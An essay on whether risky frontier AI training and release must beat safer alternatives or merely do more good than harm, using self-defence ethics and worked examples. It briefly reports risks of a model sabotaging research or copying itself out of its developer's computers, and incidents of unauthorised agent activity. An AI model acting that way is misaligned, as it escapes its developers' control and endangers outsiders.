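# Must risky AI training and deployment beat safer alternatives, or only do more good than harm?

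## Two tests for a risky practice

Companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models must decide whether to train each new model and whether to let people use it. A common defence of a risky model is that it will do more good than harm. It may, for instance, speed up medical research while also giving some help to criminals. Suppose this defence is correct, but the developer could instead offer a safer version, open to fewer users or without the most dangerous abilities, that would do nearly as much good. The original model would still do more good than harm, but that would no longer obviously settle what the developer should do.

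Under the *net-benefit test*, a risky practice is justified if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms, measured against a stated baseline. Under the *alternatives test*, it is justified only if no available alternative would secure comparable benefits with less harm. Someone who accepts the alternatives test will normally require a net benefit too, since a practice that does more harm than good does not become acceptable because nobody has thought of a better one. So the dispute is over whether a net benefit is enough. Philosophers who write about self-defence draw a similar distinction between proportionality (the harm is not excessive for the good it secures) and necessity (no less harmful way of securing the good exists).

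### Expected harm, baselines and options

A *frontier AI model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) use a similar British government definition in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* and note that the frontier moves as models improve. Their examples, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, fell behind it long ago.

*Expected harm* is the sum of each possible harm's probability multiplied by its severity. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 units and a certain loss of 10 units both have an expected harm of 10. The total depends heavily on what is counted. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit on risk might cover harm by malicious users but leave out the losses of workers whom AI displaces. They also note that a limit covering only the next 12 months would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. They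 regard present estimates of AI risk as highly unreliable, so any real figure would have a wide margin of error.

The *baseline* is the situation against which someone counts benefits and harms, often a world without the model. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at the AI developer Google DeepMind make a net-benefit claim of this kind about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. They believe that the benefits of AGI outweigh its risks, provided that developers take appropriate precautions. They grant that AGI could do no harm if nobody built it, but reject that course because it would give up the benefits.

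That argument compares building AGI with never building it. The *option set*, the list of courses of action being compared, can include more than these two. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also considers whether the benefits of AI justify the risks, and it proposes slow, careful development as the better course, with the risk of extinction reduced to a negligible level (for example, under 0.001% per century). A reader could accept every benefit that Google DeepMind expects from AGI and still prefer to develop it slowly. Google DeepMind's plan also aims to reduce harm while giving up few of the benefits, by blocking misuse and leaving beneficial uses open. But the company's stated reason for building AGI at all is that the benefits outweigh the risks.

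Choosing a baseline becomes harder once other companies have their own models. Koessler and colleagues find it unclear whether a developer should measure risk against a world without current AI systems, one with its competitors' systems, or one that also includes its own earlier systems. A developer that uses the second baseline will report only its marginal risk, which is the risk its model adds to that of its competitors' systems.

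A *comparable alternative* is an available option that delivers enough of the same benefit to replace the risky one. Electricity is an easy case because a household gets the same power from a coal plant as from a nuclear one. When the US nuclear regulator considered in 1983 how much risk to accept from nuclear plants, it looked at coal, the competing way to generate power. With AI models, the main difficulty is deciding how much of the benefit is enough, and the three versions of the alternatives test below treat this question differently.

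### Training and deployment

Developers face these comparisons more than once for the same model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines development as designing, training and fine-tuning a system and adding safeguards, and deployment as releasing it to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. Use by the developer's own staff therefore counts as deployment, and release to outsiders is a further step. Koessler and colleagues treat starting a large training run and deploying the finished model as separate "go/no-go decisions", and in each the company accepts some level of risk.

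The familiar dangers come with release: criminals may use the model, customers may rely on its mistakes, and very wide use may have effects that no single user intends. Safety testing in most industries concentrates on this stage, because a car or a toy mainly endangers the person who buys it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) sets out why AI differs. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, names three risks that exist before any customer has access:

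- Thieves may steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and use them to do harm.
- Employees may misuse the model in secret.
- The model itself may pursue goals that its developers did not intend, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's computers, and this could happen even during training.

Most of the people exposed to these risks are outside the company. If the company works in secret, they do not know about the model and have not consented to it. They also get little in return at this stage, because the developer has a working system that its staff can use, while the public has to wait for a release that may never come.

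Companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), and rules written for external deployment may miss the risks of that use. These risks are no longer hypothetical. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that unreleased models were behind the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), though some of that activity may not have come from models in training.

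METR also considers training harder to undo than deployment. A company can withdraw a model from the public or stop its own staff from using it, which ends that misuse. But if a training run has already produced a capable model, thieves can still steal the weights after the run stops. This comparison applies to models that a company runs on its own computers. If the company publishes the weights for anyone to download, it cannot call them back, so release is at least as hard to reverse as training.

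Developers have begun to treat decisions about training and deployment separately. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Two months later, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, paused the general release of new advanced models and separately delayed the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also limited internal use by introducing a 14-day wait before its researchers use a newly trained model to work on future ones.

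The reasons for the training delay match the risks of the training stage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour fits human values (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He added that no incident had prompted the delay. Under the alternatives test, Anthropic compared training a model in November with training it about six weeks later under better protection, and judged the later date a safer way to get much the same thing. It could make that comparison only before training began. A company that waits until release to look for safer alternatives has already exposed the public to the risk of theft and internal misuse.

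### Four options compared

A worked example shows how much the results of the two tests can differ. A developer has trained a model and can release it to everyone, release it only to vetted users with extra safeguards, build it into a tool for a single field, or not release it. The units are invented, and one unit of benefit counts as much as one unit of harm.

| Option | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Benefit minus harm |
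|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Restricted release | 95 | 10 | 85 |
| Narrow tool | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no release as the baseline, full release, restricted release and the narrow tool all pass the net-benefit test. A developer that applies this test alone may choose any of them. It may choose full release even though restricted release would come out 25 units better, because the test sets a bar to clear and does not require the best option. (A rule that told the developer to pick the highest net figure would select restricted release, but that is a more demanding rule.)

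The last row has zeros only because the table treats the model as already trained. The table leaves out the risk of theft and internal misuse, which is the same for all four options. If that risk came to 15 units of harm and internal use brought no benefit, training the model and locking it away would be 15 units worse than never training it. The differences between the four options would stay the same. A table for the decision to train would need to include those 15 units in all four rows and add a fifth row for not training at all.

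### Three versions of the alternatives test

What the alternatives test makes of full release depends on how one reads "comparable benefits".

On the *strict version*, an option is forbidden only if another gives at least the same benefit with less harm. Decision theorists would say that the better option dominates the worse one. No other option in the table reaches full release's benefit of 100, so full release passes, as does every other option. The strict version is hard to argue with, since a developer that ignores a dominating option accepts extra harm for no gain. But it is also very easy to satisfy, because a developer can nearly always point to some user whom the safer version serves a little worse. Full release would fail if restricted release yielded 100 units of benefit but pass if it yielded 99, so a single unit of benefit would be enough to justify 30 units of harm.

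Under the *trade-off version*, a riskier option passes only if its extra benefit justifies its extra harm. Full release fails because it adds only 5 units of benefit to restricted release, and 30 of harm. To defend it, the developer would have to argue that a unit of benefit is worth at least six units of harm. Restricted release passes because it adds 45 units of benefit and 8 of harm compared with the narrow tool. The narrow tool also passes, with 50 units of benefit and 2 of harm compared with no release, although it provides much less benefit than restricted release. The trade-off version amounts to repeating the net-benefit calculation with each safer option as the baseline. Full release is 60 units better than no release but 25 units worse than restricted release.

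Safety regulators already use something close to this. Koessler and colleagues describe a rule, common in the nuclear and maritime industries, that an operator must keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable". The operator must keep reducing risk until the sacrifice needed for a further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the gain. If lost benefit counts as a sacrifice, a developer would have to give up 5 units of benefit to remove 30 units of harm. It might not have to move from restricted release to the narrow tool, which would give up 45 units of benefit to remove 8 units of harm. But whether a ratio of more than five to one is "gross" is a matter of judgement, and critics have complained that the rule is vague. Still, the rule favours safety, because the operator must reduce risk even when the sacrifice is somewhat larger than the gain.

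The *least-harm version* requires the developer to choose the least harmful option that reaches a floor, the smallest benefit that would be good enough. At a floor of 90, full release and restricted release both qualify, and the developer must choose restricted release. At a floor of 50, it must choose the narrow tool. At any floor above 95, only full release qualifies, and the developer must choose it however much harm it does, so this version needs the net-benefit test beside it. The result depends almost entirely on who sets the floor. A developer that describes its goal as "the most capable general assistant" has already set the floor close to 100, whereas one that wants to help chemists design drugs might accept 50.

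Leaving out an option can change the verdict just as much. If restricted release is left out, full release passes the trade-off version, because it now has to beat only the narrow tool, and it offers 50 more units of benefit for 38 more of harm. Full release also becomes the only choice under the least-harm version with a floor of 90.

Examples of restricted release are usually easy to find. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, gated access and hosted access (in which the developer keeps the model on its own computers) among the possible strategies, and notes that different levels of risk may call for different ones. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. Mills, relying on more than two dozen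 unnamed sources, describes debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI that go further, over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, whether to offer outsiders products for particular fields such as science and mathematics, and whether to train new models at all. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a reason not to treat internal use as risk-free.

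## What it means for a harm to be necessary

Philosophers have studied less harmful alternatives most closely in writing about self-defence and war. Almost everyone except strict pacifists accepts that a person may sometimes kill to save a life, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), the grounds and limits of this permission are surprisingly hard to explain. Seth Lazar's *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012) lists four conditions on which philosophers generally agree: the threat must be unjustified, there must be some reason to put the defender's interests ahead of the target's, the harm must be proportionate to the threat, and the harm must be necessary to avert it. Lazar noted that philosophers had written a great deal about the first three conditions but little about necessity.

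On the simple account, a harm is necessary if nothing less harmful would avert the threat. A defender who can stop a killer by either shooting him dead or breaking his leg must break the leg. The account is right here because both options are certain to work and both harm only the killer. Most real choices lack at least one of these features.

### Where the simple account fails

In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, Jeff McMahan describes an innocent woman whom an attacker is trying to kill. She has two ways to stop him, both certain to succeed. She can break his arm, or disable him painlessly in a way that breaks a bystander's finger. The broken finger is the smaller injury, so on the simple account she should choose it. McMahan thinks she should break the arm. The attacker has made himself *liable* to that harm, meaning that by his own conduct he has lost his right not to suffer it. The bystander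 has done nothing to lose that right, so breaking the finger would wrong the bystander.

Harm to the attacker still counts. If the woman had to choose between killing him and giving the bystander a painful bruise, McMahan thinks she should cause the bruise. So the defender has to weigh each injury by its size and by the moral position of the person who suffers it. Lazar calls the result *morally weighted harm*.

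The simple account has more trouble when the options differ in their chance of success. In Lazar's example, a defender can shoot an attacker dead, with a 0.9 chance of saving his own life, or disarm her and break one of her ribs, with a 0.5 chance. Either option could avert the threat, and disarming does less harm, so the simple account requires disarming. It would do so even if disarming had only a 0.1 chance of success. On this account, the defender's own survival would hardly matter, as long as he had some chance.

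An obvious repair is to compare an option only with others that are at least as likely to work. McMahan describes this as the traditional reading of necessity. This reading gives the defender too much freedom. Suppose killing the attacker has a 0.9 chance of success, and disarming her, which would break her rib, has a 0.85 chance. The reading lets the defender kill her instead of breaking her rib, for a gain of five percentage points.

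The repair also fails when bystanders are at risk. McMahan imagines ten attackers who are about to kill 100 innocent people. A rescuer can either kill all ten attackers, with a 99% chance of saving all 100 people, or kill one attacker in a way that is certain to save them but also kills two bystanders. The traditional reading rules out the first plan because its chance of success is lower. Yet the second plan saves only one more of the 100 in expectation, and it kills two bystanders. McMahan concludes that the rescuer must accept the slightly lower chance of success.

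The answer changes when the gap is larger. In McMahan (2016), *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello*, soldiers can use a method that is certain to save 100 civilians but kills one bystander, or try a method that harms no bystander and works 80% of the time. The certain method saves 20 more civilians on average, and McMahan does not regard the bystander's death as unnecessary. Replacing "equal" chances with "similar" ones would not solve the problem, because someone would have to say how close counts as similar, and Lazar points out that the same counterexamples would reappear on either side of the new line.

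### Lazar's definition

Lazar therefore abandons thresholds. On his definition, a defensive harm is necessary if and only if a reasonable person with the defender's evidence would judge that, compared with each less harmful option, its extra reduction in risk to the people under threat justifies its extra risk of morally weighted harm.

Lazar judges whether a harm is necessary by what a reasonable person with the defender's evidence would believe. If a defender shoots an attacker dead without knowing that a hidden button under his own desk would have raised a barrier between them, Lazar counts the killing as necessary because the defender could not have been expected to know about the button. The standard can also count against a defender, since one who throws a grenade when he could have fired a single shot acts unnecessarily even if, by luck, the grenade hurts nobody. Lazar judges by evidence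 because almost any attacker could be stopped without being killed if the defender knew exactly where to aim, so a standard based on all the facts would forbid nearly all lethal self-defence.

Lazar leaves open what makes a person reasonable and when evidence counts as available. This matters for AI because a developer that never looked for a safer way to release its model will have little evidence that one exists, and the definition does not settle whether it had a duty to look.

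To measure the risk of morally weighted harm, the defender counts harm to everyone, discounting harm to the attacker but not harm to bystanders. He also counts risks, so a small chance of killing a bystander matters even if the bystander survives.

The defender compares a more harmful option with a less harmful one and asks whether what he gains from the first justifies the added harm. The two options need not be equally likely to succeed. The comparison also covers side costs. If disarming the attacker were as likely to work as killing her but would break the defender's arm, he would have to ask whether saving his arm justifies killing her.

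We can illustrate the comparison with invented weights. The defender's death counts as 100 units of harm. The attacker's death would also count as 100 if she were innocent, but her liability reduces it to 30, and her broken rib counts as 1. For simplicity, we assume that each option inflicts its harm on her whether or not it saves him.

| Option | Chance of saving the defender | Harm averted | Weighted harm to the attacker |
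|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Disarm | 50% | 50 | 1 |
| Shoot | 90% | 90 | 30 |

Shooting averts 40 more units of harm than disarming and inflicts 29 more, so it is necessary. If disarming worked 85% of the time, shooting would be unnecessary, because it would avert only 5 more units while still inflicting 29 more. With these weights, shooting stops being necessary once the chance of disarming her successfully passes 61%. Compared with doing nothing, shooting looks equally good in both cases, because it averts 90 units and inflicts 30.

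If the shot in the 50% case also has a 10% chance of killing a bystander, whose death counts as 100 units, the extra harm rises from 29 units to 39, against 40 averted. Shooting barely passes, and giving slightly more weight to harm to innocent people would reverse the result.

More than one option can satisfy Lazar's definition. Disarming passes too, because it averts 50 more units than doing nothing and inflicts only 1. A defender who is reluctant to kill may choose it even though shooting is more effective. The trade-off version of the alternatives test has the same structure, and both restricted release and the narrow tool passed it.

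McMahan reads necessity more strictly, as requiring the morally best of the proportionate options, leaving aside costs to the person acting. He allows a victim to accept two broken legs instead of killing her attacker, but he suspects that a third party with a duty to protect her may not let her legs be broken to spare the attacker. A developer resembles the third party in one respect, because many of the benefits it gives up by choosing a safer product would have gone to other people.

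### Whether necessity adds anything to proportionality

Lazar's comparison closely resembles a test of proportionality. In *Proportionality and Necessity*, Thomas Hurka (2008) argues that the necessity conditions are "comparative versions" of the proportionality conditions. To judge whether a war is proportionate, he subtracts its relevant harms from its relevant benefits and asks whether the result is good enough. To judge whether it is necessary, he makes the same calculation for each alternative and permits the war only if its result is better than any of theirs. If diplomacy would achieve everything the war would, only the difference in destruction would matter. But diplomacy usually achieves less, and if it fails it may give an aggressor time to rearm, so theוcomparison has to include benefits and these further harms too.

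Taken literally, Hurka's rule is more demanding than Lazar's. In the example above, shooting has a net benefit of 60 units and disarming has 49, so a rule that permits only the option with the best balance would forbid disarming. Lazar's rule avoids this because the defender has to justify an option only against less harmful ones.

McMahan gives a practical method for judging whether a harm is necessary by judging whether it is proportionate. Suppose a victim can kill her attacker and escape unhurt, or disable him and suffer a painful bruise. She is not required to submit to murder, so she can set that option aside and treat the bruise as what will happen unless she kills. Killing a man to avoid a bruise is plainly disproportionate, so in this case it is unnecessary. With more than two options, she would repeat the comparison, keeping the better option each time. McMahan acknowledges a serious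 objection. Different considerations may matter in different pairs, so A could be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. He suspects that every method of ranking several options faces the same difficulty.

Even if the arithmetic is the same, necessity requires more comparisons than proportionality. Lazar shows that the necessity test mostly includes the proportionality test. Suppose a defender can do nothing (A) or choose among three harmful options (B, C and D). Proportionality requires him to compare each harmful option with A. Necessity requires him to compare every pair, including the pairs with A. An option that passes all the comparisons is therefore also proportionate, but an option can beat A and still lose to C. A defender who has checked only proportionality doesn't know how the harmful options compare with each other.

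Proportionality adds something to the necessity test only when every available option is disproportionate. In one of Lazar's cases, an attacker is about to break the wrist of a defender who is standing on a pressure pad. If the defender keeps his foot there, a dart will kill the attacker, and if he lifts it, another dart will put the attacker in hospital for a year. Lifting the foot passes the necessity test because the only other option is worse, but a year in hospital is far too much harm to inflict to save a wrist. Lazar concludes that the defender should lift his foot as the lesser of two wrongs, but that this is not justified self-defence.

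Proportionality also depends on the baseline, meaning the alternative an act is compared with, and the choice of baseline can distort the result. Hurka imagines a nation that would fight an even more destructive war if it did not fight the one it is planning. The worse war cannot make the planned one proportionate, so he excludes wrongful conduct from the baseline. By the same reasoning, a developer could not defend a dangerous model by saying that it would otherwise have released a worse one. Hurka proposes comparing a war with the least beneficial course that is morally permitted. McMahan, in *Proportionate Defense*, objects that this course might be collecting debts from poor countries. The relief those countries would get while their creditor was busy fighting would then count in favour of the war.

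Whether a harm is necessary depends on which alternatives count. Hurka counts only other ways of achieving a war's own benefits. On his view, the United States might have done more good by spending the cost of the 1991 Gulf War on aid to Africa, but that does not show that the war was unnecessary. McMahan agrees that such forgone benefits fall outside both necessity and proportionality, but adds that they may still make a war wrong, for instance if the war would save 10,000 people and the same money could save 100,000 from disease. Oberman (2020), in *Killing and Rescuing*, includes some of these alternatives in the necessity test. He argues that a chance to save different people from a different threat can sometimes make a killing unnecessary, and that such chances are common in a world with so much poverty and disease. If Oberman is right, a developer that defends a risky model by citing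 the lives its medical uses would save might have to compare it with ordinary ways of saving lives, such as vaccination.

Another reason to think necessity has a basis of its own is that unnecessary harm can wrong the person who suffers it. Suppose Albert attacks Betty at a party, and she can either leave safely or kill him. If Albert lost his right not to be killed by attacking her, it is puzzling that Betty wrongs him by killing him when she could have left. *Harming, Rescuing and the Necessity Constraint on Defensive Force* (Fabre, 2021) sets out Jonathan Quong's answer, which is that even serious wrongdoers keep a right to be rescued from grave harm when the burden on the rescuer is moderate, and that Betty rescues Albert by leaving. Fabre agrees that Betty must leave but rejects this explanation. A woman who shoots a man has harmed him, and it strains language to call this a failure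 to rescue. Quong's account also seems to imply that Albert both has and lacks a right that Betty not kill him. The puzzle does not arise for bystanders, because they never lost the right.

### People who have attacked no one

The people an AI model puts at risk are in the same position as the bystanders. If criminals use a model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients have not threatened the developer or its customers, or done anything else that makes them liable to harm. A developer that exposes them to this risk must therefore rely on the other main justification for harming people, *lesser evil*, which applies when the harm prevents something much worse.

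*Justifying Harm* (Rodin 2011) illustrates the difference between lesser-evil and liability justifications with a man who knocks over a bystander and bruises his ribs while running to save an infant from a cliff edge. The man acts rightly, but he still infringes the bystander's rights and owes him an apology or compensation, whereas someone who kills a murderer to save the murderer's victim owes the murderer nothing. Fifty attackers may each be liable to be killed in defence of one victim, because a liability justification applies to each attacker separately. A lesser-evil justification depends on the total harm to everyone. This total matters for a technology with worldwide effects, because a one-in-a-million risk of death looks trivial to any one person but amounts to 8,000 expected deaths among eight billion people.

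The discount on harm to attackers also doesn't apply to these people, and in practice harm to them counts for more than an equal benefit to someone else. McMahan notes that the name "lesser evil" is misleading here, because the harm prevented must be substantially greater than the harm caused, not just slightly greater. In one of his examples, he stipulates that soldiers may kill one bystander as a side effect of saving five people, but not if they would save fewer.

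Nobody has established such a ratio for AI, but five to one shows how much the weight can matter. In the earlier worked example, full release (100 units of benefit, 40 of harm) fails even the net-benefit test once a unit of harm counts for more than 2.5 units of benefit, and at five to one it is 100 units worse than no release. Restricted release (95 units of benefit, 10 of harm) still passes easily at that ratio, but its lead over the narrow tool shrinks to 5 units, and it disappears at a weight of about 5.6. A heavier weight on harm can therefore change which of the safer options is best, as well as strengthen the case against full release.

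The right weight depends partly on who benefits. McMahan thinks that benefits equal to the harms may be enough if the same people receive both. A developer could argue that AI meets this condition because the public as a whole bears its risks and will share in its medical and economic gains. The argument is more convincing for a widely used model than for one still in training, when, as METR observed, outsiders bear risks and get little in return. It also works only for people who actually gain, since a programmer's higher output does not compensate a patient whose hospital shuts down.

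The kind of harm matters too. Rodin thinks it may be right to burn an acre of someone's land to stop a fire that would destroy five acres, but wrong to deliberately kill one innocent person to save five. His explanation is partly that only the landowner can be compensated. A developer could repay money that people lost to fraud committed with its model, if it set up a way to do so, but it could not compensate people killed by a biological weapon. Both harms are easier to justify than deliberate killing because developers do not intend them, though Rodin still counts unintended harm.

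Rodin also limits which benefits can count toward justifying a harm. In one example, a surgeon drives through town at 200 miles per hour to keep a promise to be home by six, reasoning that if he kills a pedestrian, he can use the organs to save a patient who would otherwise die. Rodin rejects this because the benefit comes from the very harm that needs justifying. The benefit would count if the surgeon were speeding home to collect his wife, also a surgeon, for a life-saving operation. By the same principle, a developer could not defend a risky release on the ground that an accident would at least lead governments to take AI safety seriously.

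Hurka excludes more benefits than this in the case of war, arguing that a boost to economic output cannot make an otherwise disproportionate war proportionate. That restriction does not carry over easily to AI, because a war needs a just cause, usually the prevention of some serious wrong, whereas economic gain is a normal reason to develop a technology.

Justifying a harm as a lesser evil, rather than by the victim's liability, still requires comparing alternatives. Lazar thinks a harm probably must be necessary, in his sense, to be justified as a lesser evil. McMahan likewise permits harm to people who are not liable only when it is necessary to prevent a much greater harm. Rodin emphasizes proportionality and treats both kinds of justification as forms of it. But even on his account, the man running to the infant would find it hard to excuse bruising the bystander's ribs if he had room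 to run around the bystander. If Lazar and McMahan are right, a developer that relies on a lesser-evil justification is committed to some form of the alternatives test, though it may still dispute which alternatives are available, especially when they depend on other developers' cooperation.

It can also dispute whether these standards apply to small risks. Someone who drives to the cinema puts pedestrians at slight risk for a trivial benefit, but few people would require her to prove that she was preventing a substantially greater harm. Perhaps this is because most pedestrians also benefit from living in a society where people may drive. That brings the case close to McMahan's exception for harms and benefits that fall on the same people. This explanation offers weaker support for a developer whose model might kill a very large number of people, most of whom never agreed to the risk and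 some of whom would gain nothing from the model.

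## Arguments for requiring comparison with safer alternatives

Writers on self-defence mostly assume that a justified harm must be necessary, and they argue about what necessity means. Someone who thinks a net benefit is enough needs a reason to accept this requirement, particularly for technologies, where there is usually no attacker. One moral argument is that a benefit cannot justify a harm that is not needed to achieve it. Another is that people put at risk can have a complaint that remains even if the total benefits outweigh the harms. Two practical arguments concern how people make such decisions. A harmful part of a package can go unnoticed when the whole package is judged beneficial, and people may be better at ranking risks than at measuring them.

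### Harm that the benefit does not require

An ambulance driver takes a dying patient to hospital through a crowded market, at some risk to the shoppers. An empty road would have been just as fast. Compared with leaving the patient at home, the trip does far more good than harm, so it passes the net-benefit test. But the patient's life is a reason to drive to the hospital, and it gives the driver no reason to go through the market. The general argument runs as follows:

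1. Exposing other people to harm needs a justification, and the justification on offer is the benefit.
2. If an available option would secure the same benefit without the harm, the benefit does not justify the harm.
3. Some practices whose benefits exceed their harms have an alternative of this kind.
4. Therefore, a practice can have a net benefit and still be unjustified.

A defender of the net-benefit test will dispute the second premise. If doing nothing is permissible and the risky practice is better than doing nothing, it seems odd to condemn the practice.

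Joe Horton's "The All or Nothing Problem" (2017) contains a case in which this reasoning fails. Pummer's *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019) describes the case. Two children face a deadly threat, and you can do nothing, save one child by sacrificing your arms, or save both by sacrificing your arms. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so large. But saving only one child seems wrong, even though it is much better than saving neither, because saving the other as well would require no further sacrifice. So an act can improve on a permissible baseline and still be wrong because a third option is available.

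Pummer notes that the case violates a principle of rational choice known as expansion consistency. Under this principle, if two options are both permissible when they are the only ones, adding a third should leave both permissible or make both wrong. If you could save only one child, you could permissibly save that child or do nothing. Once you can save both, saving one becomes wrong while doing nothing remains permissible. Under the alternatives test, a new option can likewise make an existing one wrong. Full release of an AI model might be acceptable until someone works out how to offer a restricted version, and unacceptable afterwards, even though its benefits and harms have not changed.

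The analogy with AI is imperfect. In Horton's case the better option requires no extra sacrifice from the rescuer, whereas a developer may have to pay for safeguards or lose customers. The better option is also at least as good for both children, whereas a restricted model will serve some users less well. Pummer's variant addresses this second difference. Six children are in danger, and by sacrificing your arms you can save either one of them or the other five, so saving the five is worse for the one. Pummer admits that intuitions are weaker here, but he still thinks it is wrong to save the one. If he is right, a developer cannot defend full release merely by pointing to a user whom the restricted version would serve less well.

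Horton raised the case because it has an awkward consequence. If doing nothing is permissible and saving only one child is wrong, it seems to follow that you ought to save neither child rather than save only one. Suppose you dislike one of the children and will never save both. Then you apparently ought to let both die. Pummer makes this look worse with a case in which you can save 100 children, or save the same 100 and also prevent another child from losing a foot. Either rescue requires you to die in agony in a pit of red-hot coals. By the same reasoning, someone willing to save the hundred but not the foot ought to save nobody.

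The same problem arises for a developer that refuses to offer a restricted version of its model. If full release is wrong and withholding the model is permissible, the developer should apparently withhold it. In the earlier example, withholding it would give up a net benefit of 60 units. This is a serious objection, because following a rule meant to prevent harm would then lead to a much worse total.

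Horton answers that your obligations depend on what you are willing to sacrifice. If you are willing to give up your arms to save one child, you can't cite losing them as a reason not to save both. You ought to save both, and if you won't, you ought to save one. Pummer objects that this implies nobody who makes a sacrifice for others ever goes beyond the call of duty, because their willingness already made the sacrifice a duty. He also objects that the view is harsher on generous people. If one person is willing to lose his arms but in the end keeps them, and another was never willing, only the first has done wrong.

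Pummer prefers to reject the step from "doing nothing is permissible and saving one is wrong" to "you ought to do nothing rather than save one". The step works in some cases, such as when you aren't going to say something nice and so ought to say nothing rather than something nasty. But in Horton's case, saving one child is morally better than saving none, and is wrong only because saving both is better still. So Pummer proposes a conditional permission: you ought to save both or neither, but if you are not going to save both, you may save one or none. Saving only one child is still wrong, but it doesn't follow that someone who won't save both ought to save neither.

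This permission does not automatically apply to a developer. The rescuer who saves one child injures nobody else, whereas full release harms people who would have been safe if the developer had done nothing. They can still object that the harm was avoidable, even if the developer was never going to avoid it. Pummer also thinks the next-best option is sometimes wrong to choose. In another of his cases, you can sacrifice both arms to save either a child's left arm or that arm and another child's life. Saving only the arm is arguably so disrespectful to the child who dies that, if you will not save the life, you should do nothing. So even if full release does more good than harm, a developer who refuses to choose the restricted version may still be wrong to go ahead. A regulator that can only approve or ban a model cannot choose the restricted version, so it might reasonably approve a release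 that the developer was wrong to propose.

### What people put at risk can object to

Totals also don't show who bears the harm. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. One option is to send in the only available repairman, who will fix the leak but then has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. The other is to let the gas out, which gives each of 10,000 people nearby a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman leads to 0.9 expected deaths, compared with 10 from letting the gas out. Hansson thinks a rational person may still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to impose so high a risk on one individual.

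An argument for considering alternatives can start from the same concern for individuals:

1. Each person has a right not to be put at risk by others, unless something overrides that right.
2. Whoever imposes a risk must be able to justify it to the person who bears it, and a larger gain for other people is not enough by itself.
3. If a safer option would give those other people much the same benefit, nobody can justify the avoidable part of the risk to her.
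4. Therefore, whoever imposes a risk must compare it with safer options.

Hansson defends the first two premises. He rejects the usual rule in risk analysis, that a risk is acceptable if total benefits outweigh total risks, and looks for a replacement by starting with a strict rule and loosening it. If each person exposed had to gain more than they risked, all traffic would stop, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's driving. Letting people impose the same risk on each other would permit driving but still rule out many factories. You may live near a factory whose product you never use and buy the product of another factory that endangers someone else. Hansson therefore allows a risk if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. But a society in which poor workers do all the dangerous jobs for a marginal gain would satisfy that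 rule, so he adds that the system must be equitable. Under his approach, the risk-taker must justify exposing a particular person to the risk, rather than show that the risk is acceptable in itself.

Hansson's final rule does not mention safer alternatives, so the third premise needs separate support. BMJ's *Covid-19 and the ethics of risk* (2020) holds that a risk's benefits should outweigh its harms and that whoever imposes the risk should take special care to minimise it, for instance by giving frontline workers high-quality protective equipment. A hospital that saved thousands of patients but refused to buy masks for its nurses would meet the first requirement and fail the second. The nurses could accept that the hospital should stay open and still object to working without masks.

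Contractualism, a moral theory, makes this comparison central. On T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, quotes Scanlon as explaining that it is unreasonable to reject a principle for burdening you when "every alternative principle would impose much greater burdens on others". So the strength of an objection depends on the alternatives. Suppose one principle lets developers release a dangerous model to everybody and another lets them release it only to vetted users. A person killed by an attacker who used the model has a much stronger objection to the first principle than a user who must prove her identity has to the second. Scanlon also compares objections one person at a time, so the inconvenience of millions of users does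 not add up to outweigh one death.

The outcomes in that example are known. When outcomes are uncertain, contractualists disagree about whether to judge complaints before or after the outcome is known. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains the dispute with a case from Johann Frick in which a virus will kill one million children unless someone produces one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | Result | Strongest complaint beforehand | Strongest complaint afterwards |
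|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child lives but with one leg paralysed | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying | A 0.1% risk of death | Death |
| 3 | 999,000 children survive unharmed and 1,000 identified children die | Certain death | Death |

Compared with doing nothing, all three vaccines do far more good than harm, so the net-benefit test permits any of them. But contractualists on both sides of the dispute would reject Vaccine 3 when Vaccine 1 is available, because 1,000 identified children would die so that others could avoid a paralysed leg.

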